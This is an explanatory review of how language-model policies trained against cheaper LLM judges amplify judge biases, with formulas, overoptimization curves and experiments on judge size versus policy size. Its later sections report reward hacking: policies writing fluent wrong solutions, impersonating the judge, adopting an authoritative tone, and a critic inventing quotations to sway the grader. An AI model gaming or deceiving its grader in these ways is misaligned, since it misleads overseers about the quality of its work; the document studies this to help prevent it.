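# Which properties of a cheap judge are amplified when stronger models are trained against it

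## Cheap judges and how models are trained against them

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. During post-training, developers shape how it behaves. Much of that work is a loop in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For a math problem with a known solution, a short program can score the answers by comparing the final number with the answer key. No such program exists for an essay or a medical explanation, so developers use a second language model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Any model that scores its answers is a judge, and the score is the proxy reward, because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly at the scale of training.

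A judge may make mistakes such as rewarding length, missing a false step in an argument, or giving the same text a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next. The policy learns only from the scores, so training can amplify some of these mistakes, meaning that the behavior they reward becomes far more common in the policy's outputs than it was before. Other mistakes have little effect on the policy. Whether a mistake is amplified depends on the judge, on what the policy already wrote before training, and on how strongly training optimizes the score.

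### Why the judge is usually smaller

The main reason is volume, since every sampled answer needs its own score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a run with 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and 100,000 batches, or about 400 million calls to the judge. At that volume, doubling the judge's speed can save days of computing on a large cluster. The guide's example replaces a judge of 7 billion parameters with one of 350 million.

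The compute a judge needs depends largely on whether it writes out its reasoning. A judge that outputs only a number reads the finished answer in one pass, which takes considerably less compute than writing the answer token by token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. A judge that writes out its reasoning first loses that advantage. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran their reasoning judges on four machines of eight GPUs each and the policy on four more, so grading took half the hardware. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* warns customers who train its models with their own graders that a reasoning grader may take ten times as long as one that does not reason, and advises them to pick the smallest grader that meets their quality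 requirements. Sampling, updating and grading also share one compute budget, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) stresses, so a judge that uses more compute means fewer answers or fewer updates.

Two open models from 2025 show how large models are usually trained against cheaper judges. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA trained its 253-billion-parameter LN-Ultra for general helpfulness against a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which is cheap only by comparison. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a much smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, that Prime Intellect used for mathematics problems. A rule-based program first compared the final answer with the key. The judge then re-checked every answer the program marked wrong, because the program rejected a non-negligible share of correct ones.

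NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so the company built a judge from the Ultra model itself. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA later trained a new variant of that judge with a penalty on long reasoning, partly to speed up policy training.

### Kinds of judge

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs: people, or another language model, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard recipe fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

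P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Equivalently, the score difference equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer, as in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). Only differences matter, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Preferences the raters shared therefore become part of r, including any preference for answers that agree with them.

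An LLM judge is a language model with written grading instructions. It can score answers singly, in pairs or in lists, with or without a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training Qwen3-8B against two 8-billion-parameter reward models and against a prompted Qwen3-8B judge. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's score rose from 22.4 to 25.4 and 26.4 with the reward models and to 32.7 with the prompted judge. A language model also grades that benchmark, so part of the lead may come from preferences shared by the prompted judge and the benchmark's judge. Whole-number grades make a coarse reward. Liu and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 0 to 9 and used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 yields 6.5.

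A rubric grader breaks the judgement into a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, and a smaller one, gpt-4o-mini, check answers against them. In the explicit version the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is that criterion's weight: 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. Take a rubric with two essential criteria, one important and one optional. An answer that misses only the important one gets 2.3 / 3.0, or 0.77. In the implicit version the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10. That version did best overall, although it gives up some of the transparency that makes a checklist attractive.

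Large pipelines combine these kinds of judge. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fixed rules for criteria such as format, a prompted 72-billion-parameter judge for when there is a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for when there isn't.

### Turning scores into a different policy

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a judge. Developers sample n answers to each prompt, without changing the policy's weights, and keep the one the judge scores highest. They can do this while serving users or to collect examples for a model to imitate. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA sampled several replies from another company's model, GLM-5, and kept the one its reward model rated highest.

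Reinforcement learning changes the weights. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift toward whatever text scores highest, however odd, so developers often charge it for moving away from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where E is the average over answers from the trained policy π, and π_base is the starting policy. The KL divergence is an average over the same answers: take how many times likelier each has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithm. The constant β, the inverse temperature, sets the optimization pressure, and a large β makes drifting cheap. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal.) If training could reach the exact maximum, the result would be

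π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

with Z the average of e^(β·r) over the starting policy's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to one. So the ideal policy is the old one reweighted. An answer that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of e^β, about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

Real training approaches this in small steps, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the method in most of the runs above. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and converts each score r_i into an advantage:

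A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, within a limit on the size of each update. Suppose seven of eight answers score 5 and the eighth scores 9. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others −0.4 each. If the eighth scored 5.1 instead, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A preference worth a tenth of a point can therefore affect the update as much as a real four-point difference in quality, if nothing else makes the scores in the group differ.

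The KL penalty is optional in GRPO. NVIDIA gave it a weight of 0.001 for LN-Ultra. Liu and colleagues dropped it after finding that it did not improve their results.

### Bias, blind spot and noise

A judge has a bias if it rewards a feature more than the feature is worth to a careful reader. One way to measure the reward is to delete the feature, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much the score drops. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the average drop the feature's price. The price of two features together can differ from the sum of their separate prices. In the paper's small reward model, deleting headers and bold type lowered an answer's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49.

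A blind spot is an error that does not change the judge's score. For example, the judge gives a proof with an invalid step the same score as a correct version of that proof. Blind spots can also deny the policy credit it deserves. INTELLECT-3's rule-based checker failed to recognise some correct answers, and the second judge can correct this. But because the second judge checks only answers already marked wrong, its mistakes can add undeserved credit but never remove credit.

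Random noise is the part of a judge's error that is unrelated to anything in the answer, as when the judge gives the same answer a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next.

The line between noise and bias is not always clear. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, separates two sources of error in the reward model itself. The reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly, and it overfits its training data. Overfitting looks like noise across a large set of answers. But if it makes the reward model consistently score one odd phrase too high, the error is a bias for a policy that uses that phrase.

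### The covariance rule

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for what the ideal policy does with all this. Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it does not. Then

(share with the trait after training) − (share before) = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the starting policy's answers to a prompt. The proof takes two lines. After reweighting, the trait's share is the average of g·e^(β·r) divided by Z. The old share is the average of g, which equals the average of g times the average of e^(β·r), again divided by Z. The difference between the two numerators is the definition of a covariance. When β is small the right-hand side is close to β · Cov(g, r), so under light training a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it.

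For a yes-or-no trait, odds are easier to work with. Training multiplies the trait's odds by the average of e^(β·r) among answers with the trait, divided by the same average among answers without it. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers end with an unneeded compliment, that compliments make no difference to quality, and that the judge overpays them by one point and treats the two groups alike otherwise. At β = 3 the odds go up by a factor of e^3, or about 20, from 0.0204 to 0.41. That is a share of 29%. The same calculation for other starting points, with the same one-point bias, gives these shares after training:

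| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The top row stays at zero because reweighting can only multiply existing probabilities. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* similarly tells customers that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. In a real run, however, a language model gives some small probability to almost any text, and each update changes what the policy will sample next. How often a flaw appears at the start still strongly affects which flaws spread first.

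When the training pressure β is high, an audit that compares only mean scores can miss a trait that training will amplify. Suppose 99 in every 100 answers with some trait score one point below ordinary answers, and the hundredth scores three points above. The trait's mean score is almost a point below that of ordinary answers, and at β = 1 its odds fall by nearly half. At β = 3, the rare high scorers dominate the exponential average and the odds rise about 81-fold, which takes a trait from 2% of answers to 62%.

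For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result:

(share with the trait after selection) − (share before) = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the answer's fractional rank under the judge, meaning the probability that a fresh answer from the same policy scores no higher. Because only rank matters, increasing a bias has no further effect once every answer with the favored trait outranks every answer without it. If the trait is a compliment, best-of-16 then returns one whenever at least one of the 16 samples contains it. For a compliment that appears in 2% of answers, this happens 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, of the time. Best-of-n can multiply a trait's share by at most n, while the KL version has no such limit.

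Under this rule, bias, noise and blind spots have different effects. Bias enters the exponent directly. Noise has no covariance with any trait on average, so it doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction, though under GRPO it widens the spread of scores and so weakens every real signal. The effect of blind spots falls between these two. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are sound, 30% contain an error the judge catches, and 10% contain an error it misses and therefore scores as sound. Strong training removes the 30%. The remaining answers keep their relative proportions, so the share with the missed error grows from 10% to 14%. These answers can't become more common relative to sound ones unless something else about them earns a higher score.

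Shapira and colleagues note that the formula describes an ideal limit in which training reaches the exact optimum. Wang and colleagues tested how well it holds in practice. They took partly trained policies of 1.7 billion parameters and replaced the reward model with edited copies that gave more or less reward for features such as headers, lists and closing summaries. They then predicted how the policies would respond, using the covariance between each feature and the change in score in answers sampled beforehand. Excluding two edits that were followed by runaway answer length, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which it was consistent. It also explained 82% of the movement in headers, lists and length after 200 steps. With GRPO, tested on half as many starting policies, it explained 75%.

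But the policies moved less than a quarter as far as the exact optimum implies. This fits Wang and colleagues' other derivation, in which each small update shifts a feature by its covariance with the reward. The Price equation in evolutionary biology describes the same relation, with a trait's average in a population changing by its covariance with reproductive success.

A second forecast, based only on changes in how much the score dropped when each feature was deleted, explained 50%. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7%, against 84% for the covariance forecast. The edits had assigned no explicit score to length, but longer answers tended to contain the features whose reward had increased, and they also scored higher. A list of a judge's known biases is therefore an incomplete guide to what training will amplify, because traits that occur alongside a highly rewarded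 feature spread too. This evidence comes from a single small policy model and its reward models, but it is still the most direct test of the rule in real training.

### Safe transfer

The proxy reward cannot show whether training went well. In the compliment example, the average score rises by 0.27 points although no answer improves. Testing on new prompts does not reveal the problem, because the judge overrates compliments there too. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting: an overfitted model does worse on new data, whereas a policy that exploits its judge does better on new data by the judge's measure but worse by the measure people care about.

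Safe transfer means that training against the judge improves quality as measured by a better standard, called the gold standard, without making any unwanted trait more common. The gold standard evaluates the policy but is not used to train it. It may be an answer key, an exact checker or a stronger judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model much larger than the judges they trained. The best-known set-up, which Lambert describes, comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Querying people throughout training would cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and trained smaller judges on comparisons it labelled. Researchers could then look for overoptimization, the point where the proxy reward from a smaller judge keeps rising but the gold score starts to fall.

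Evaluations need to measure unwanted traits separately, because an overall score can rise while one of them spreads. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new model, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. A gold standard also helps only where its errors differ from the cheap judge's. If both overrate headers, both scores rise when the model adds more of them.

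## Judge size, policy size and the gap between them

The covariance rule has no term for the size of the policy or the judge. If a very large policy and a small one wrote the same answers with the same probabilities, and the same judge scored them, ideal training would change both policies identically. Size can therefore only have an indirect effect. A larger policy writes different answers and may find the high-scoring ones in fewer updates, and a larger judge makes different mistakes. Developers routinely train large policies against smaller judges, so it matters which of these effects is strong.

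One view is that the risk of a policy exploiting its judge depends on how the judge's ability compares with the policy's. If so, a judge that was good enough for last year's policy becomes unsafe as policies improve. NVIDIA's remark that larger policies increasingly exploited its smaller reward models fits this view. The competing view is that the risk depends on the judge's own errors, so a judge that is hard to fool stays hard to fool when the policy gets stronger.

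The gap account comes partly from older work on reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed reward functions and found that more capable agents often earned higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game whose outcome depends on the difference in general capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code. Neither study trained a language model against an LLM judge, so they make the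 gap account plausible but don't test it in that setting.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had their 6-billion-parameter gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers. They set a tenth aside for validation and used the rest to train proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning separately, and tracked the gold model's score.

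As their measure of optimization pressure they took d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence follows from the number of samples alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is natural. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which the gold score initially rises, and β sets how fast the gains shrink and eventually turn into losses. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start. They arrived at the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

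They also suggest what the two coefficients stand for. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then buys real quality in the proportion

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

so if the two variances are equal, half of each point gained is real. Noise of this kind lowers α relative to the slope of the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, there must be a second kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the judge learned from. A judge may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of its training data, and go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

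The peak of the best-of-n curve takes one line of calculus. The slope of d·(α − β·d) is α − 2β·d, which is zero at

d* = α / 2β, where the gain is α² / 4β

An invented judge with α = 1 and β = 0.2 gives a peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. By the KL formula, reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 1.25, a divergence of about 1.56, which best-of-12 reaches. The largest possible gain halves to 0.625, but the number of samples at which it occurs drops more than a hundredfold, because n grows exponentially with the divergence. A developer who kept sampling up to 1,400 with the worse judge would gain nothing, because the gain at d = 2.5 is 2.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.5) = 0.

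For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d*, so the safe distance depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. A KL limit for one method can't be used for the other, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and also much further before the gold score started to fall.

β declined smoothly as judges got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted judges of every size, so the whole advantage of a larger judge showed up in β. Training on four times as many comparisons also helped, but showing a judge the same comparisons four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of all sizes did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two judges with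 the same validation loss resist optimization equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. If that holds, parameter count matters mainly because it makes a judge more accurate.

When trained against a judge with only 12 million parameters, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy had been expected to exploit the judge sooner. The difference between proxy and gold score was also nearly the same for both policies, though the larger one gained less from training because its answers were better to begin with. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter judge. I would put some weight on that repetition because this judge is larger than one policy and smaller than the other. If being larger than the judge had a large effect on how a policy exploits it, the two policies' results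 should have differed visibly.

Still, the paper compares only two policies from one model family, one five times the size of the other. Its gold standard is a reward model, so the curves leave out any errors human raters make. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Crossing judges with policies

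Replacing the judge with a weaker one while keeping the same policy also changes the gap between them, so either change could explain the result. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing several judges with two policies, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Before training against a judge, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Each judge was given the problem and the solution but no answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" as the answer. Wang used GRPO without a KL penalty, in 42 runs of 150 to 250 steps covering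 12 pairings.

The measure of judge quality is the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Wang computed it before training, on the policy's own answers. For the depth of hacking, Wang set a cutoff that 80% of the policy's correct answers passed at the start, and then counted how many wrong answers passed it. That share is the false-positive rate, FPR, and FPR₀ is its value before training. The depth is

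h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later on, h is 0.5. These are the 12 pairings, sorted by AUC:

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Steps until h reaches 0.3 | Average h, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
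| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be less deeply fooled in steps 101 to 150 (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

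Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy (the judge's lead). Before running any training with the 3-billion-parameter (3B) Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the weaker judge had the bigger lead because it faced the weaker policy. The gap account predicts that a bigger lead should delay hacking, or at least not speed it up, but in both comparisons hacking came sooner with the bigger lead. In the first, h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy (lead 2.40), and after about 90 steps with the 7B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy (lead 1.49). In the second, it took 19 steps with the 1.5B Qwen judge and the smaller policy (lead 1.76), and 37 steps with the 3B Qwen judge and the larger policy (lead 0.99).

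These comparisons count against a simple version of the gap account, but they rest on two to four runs per pairing, and the full set of 12 pairings is inconclusive. The depth of hacking correlates at −0.30 with the judge's lead, with an interval that includes zero. That looks much weaker than −0.69, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero, and Wang notes that all these intervals are too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Part of the difficulty is that, with only two policies, the lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus one of two constants, so lead and AUC can rank pairings differently only across policies.

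A judge's AUC also depends on the policy whose answers it scores. All four judges that scored answers from both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the 1.5B Qwen judge, it was 0.68 instead of 0.74. AUC, the judge account's best predictor, therefore already includes a bit of the effect that the gap account describes.

With the judge held fixed, policy size made no consistent difference to the depth of hacking, probably because the larger policy's wrong answers were more convincing but less frequent, and at this scale the two effects roughly cancelled. Early in training, the 3B Qwen judge passed 36% of the larger policy's wrong answers and 27% of the smaller policy's. But only about half of the larger policy's samples were wrong, compared with three-quarters of the smaller one's. Wrong answers that the judge passed therefore made up roughly 18% of the larger policy's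 samples and 20% of the smaller one's. The larger policy's share was also somewhat lower with the other three judges.

The policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions. In one example that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, every line is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted wrong answers, 20 from each of 11 pairings. In 127 of them the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, and in 54 it was a slip in arithmetic. A handful were actually correct, but the automatic parser had misread them. The answers contained no magic strings or padding, and the mistakes in them were ones the policies already made before training.

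None of the 12 pairings detectably improved the policy's mathematics. The largest average gain on held-out problems at any point in training was under four percentage points. Meanwhile, the share of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers that the 3B Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Under the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. Accuracy on the training samples did rise in most runs. In the four pairings with such a rise that Wang checked at step 50, it came mostly from the policy's random samples settling on the answers it would already have given when always picking the most likely token, rather than from learning to solve more problems.

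Wang then ran the same recipe with the answer key as the reward, to test whether the recipe could improve the policies. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge caused that policy's earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy, which most of the pairings used, gained 2.2 points with an interval that includes zero, so we can't tell whether the judge was the cause there. The experiment therefore shows how fast a policy moves into errors that the judge had from the beginning, rather than reproducing the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

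Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, although the OLMo-2 difference was borderline. But judges of similar size differed a great deal between families. Among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all facing the 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2, so a developer who picked a judge by parameter count could have ended up with either extreme. AUC ranks the three correctly, but its values (0.885, 0.842 and 0.829) are too close together to warn a developer how much the depths differ.

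Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, the 0.6B Qwen3 judge with the 1.5B policy. This judge lasted 18 steps, about as long as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge (17 steps), which gives no sign that the size gap had an effect. But the Qwen3 judge solved 58.5% of the problems itself, nearly as many as the policy, so it wasn't really a weaker model judging a stronger one. The 3B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the same policy but lasted 34 steps.

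Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. Of eight candidates, the best on the first eight pairings was a slope measuring how steeply the chance of being correct rises with the judge's raw score. Wang fixed this choice and the resulting predictions before training against three judges not used in the selection. The slope got two of the three pairwise orderings right and AUC got all three. But a random predictor would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so this is weak evidence about which predictor is better.

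### A judge that the policy overtakes

Wang's policies were weak, and nearly all the judges were at least as large. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the opposite case at a much larger scale. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution, reasoned about it and voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The judge itself could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

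They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 when the verdicts match the answer key perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong answers, which gives an MCC of 0.63. If the policy then learns to make its wrong answers persuasive, so that the judge accepts 25 of the 30, the number of accepted answers rises from 75 to 90 while the MCC falls to about 0.15.

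Something similar happened in training, where reward kept rising while the judge's MCC declined steadily. The policy's accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, whereas the same policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues describe cruder tricks than those in Wang's runs. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary in which it impersonated the judge. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

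When they next weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. The policy was the same in both conditions, so weakening the judge also widened the gap, and either the worse judge or the wider gap could explain the faster hacking. People often have this kind of result in mind when they say that a wide gap is dangerous. The paper's abstract states that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", but none of its experiments changes the size of the policy.

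A side result helps explain why a judge's errors are so easy to amplify. When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened it less than it did with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are specific to particular kinds of question, whereas whatever fools the judge tends to work on all of them. If so, the policy could learn a trick on a few prompts and use it on the rest.

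### Adding a critic

The paper mainly studies debate as a remedy. The policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r. Training updates the same model in both roles, and the judge stays frozen.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7% instead of declining. That peak recovers about 45% of the gap between the judge-only run and the answer key. The two-point improvement is small, and the authors acknowledge that their estimate of 99.9% confidence in it is too high because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that holds its peak is more useful than one that reaches the same accuracy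 only briefly.

The stability of the debate runs should also be discounted somewhat, because they trained the policy more slowly. Their learning rate was four times lower than in the judge-only run, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so at any given step the policy had been under much less optimization pressure. This may account for some of the delay in hacking, but slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak or why the policy did not impersonate the judge in the debate runs.

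The critic is also a policy trained against the judge, and it learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalize anything longer. Even with the 150-word cap, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. They think a critic will probably hack the judge unless something restrains it, but they acknowledge that a short limit also prevents it from explaining a subtle error properly.

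The critic behaved worse with the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy, and brought the accuracy close to what the policy reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. With the normal judge, the extra round brought no advantage. A capable policy can thus make up for some of a judge's weakness when training sets two copies of it against each other. This complicates the gap account, because the ability that lets a policy find flaws in the judge can also be used to point out errors in a solution.

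### How far the evidence separates the two accounts

The cleanest test of the gap account is to fix the judge and make the policy stronger. Gao and colleagues did this with two policies and found that policy size had almost no effect at equal KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three larger policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all against one weak rubric grader. At every size, the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

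The best evidence for the gap account comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. The gold score came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. Under a 4B judge that reasons before it answers, the results fit the gap account's prediction. The 8B policy's gold score peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy's around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460.

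But the 8B policy also reached the highest peak of the four. The same 8B policy peaked at step 450 when trained against a different kind of 4B judge, one that answers without reasoning, so the early decline depended on the judge as well. Each curve is a single run plotted against training steps rather than distance from the starting policy. If a larger policy moves further per step, it would peak earlier even if it were no better at exploiting the judge. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy moved less per step, but we can't assume the same happened here.

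Other results suggest that hacking may not consistently rise or fall with policy size. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a hacking rate of 8% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 45% to 50% for policies with 7 to 8 billion. This resembles the thresholds that Pan and colleagues saw, and Wang's two small policies could both lie below such a threshold. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger policies trained on images and text, although some hacking remained at 32 billion parameters. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding agents' scores drop less when hidden tests replace the visible ones they worked towards, but this is only indirect evidence about judges because the grading is done by tests. Stronger models may have less need to cheat in these two cases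 because they can do the task.

I think the evidence better supports the judge account when the policy is no stronger than its judge, or only moderately stronger. Judge quality changed the outcome in all three main experiments, while varying policy size under a fixed judge usually changed it little. The question is open for policies far more capable than their judge. Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing that case, but we can't settle the question with their design. We still need an experiment with policies from one family, some much weaker and some much stronger than a fixed judge from the same family, with several runs each and comparisons at equal KL divergence.

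On either account, a better judge helps a developer with a fixed budget, and it can help even when the judge is already larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, Raychev and colleagues raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719 by replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one. Neither judge reasoned before answering. That Elo difference means the policy trained against the 14B judge would win about 79% of comparisons under the gold judge.

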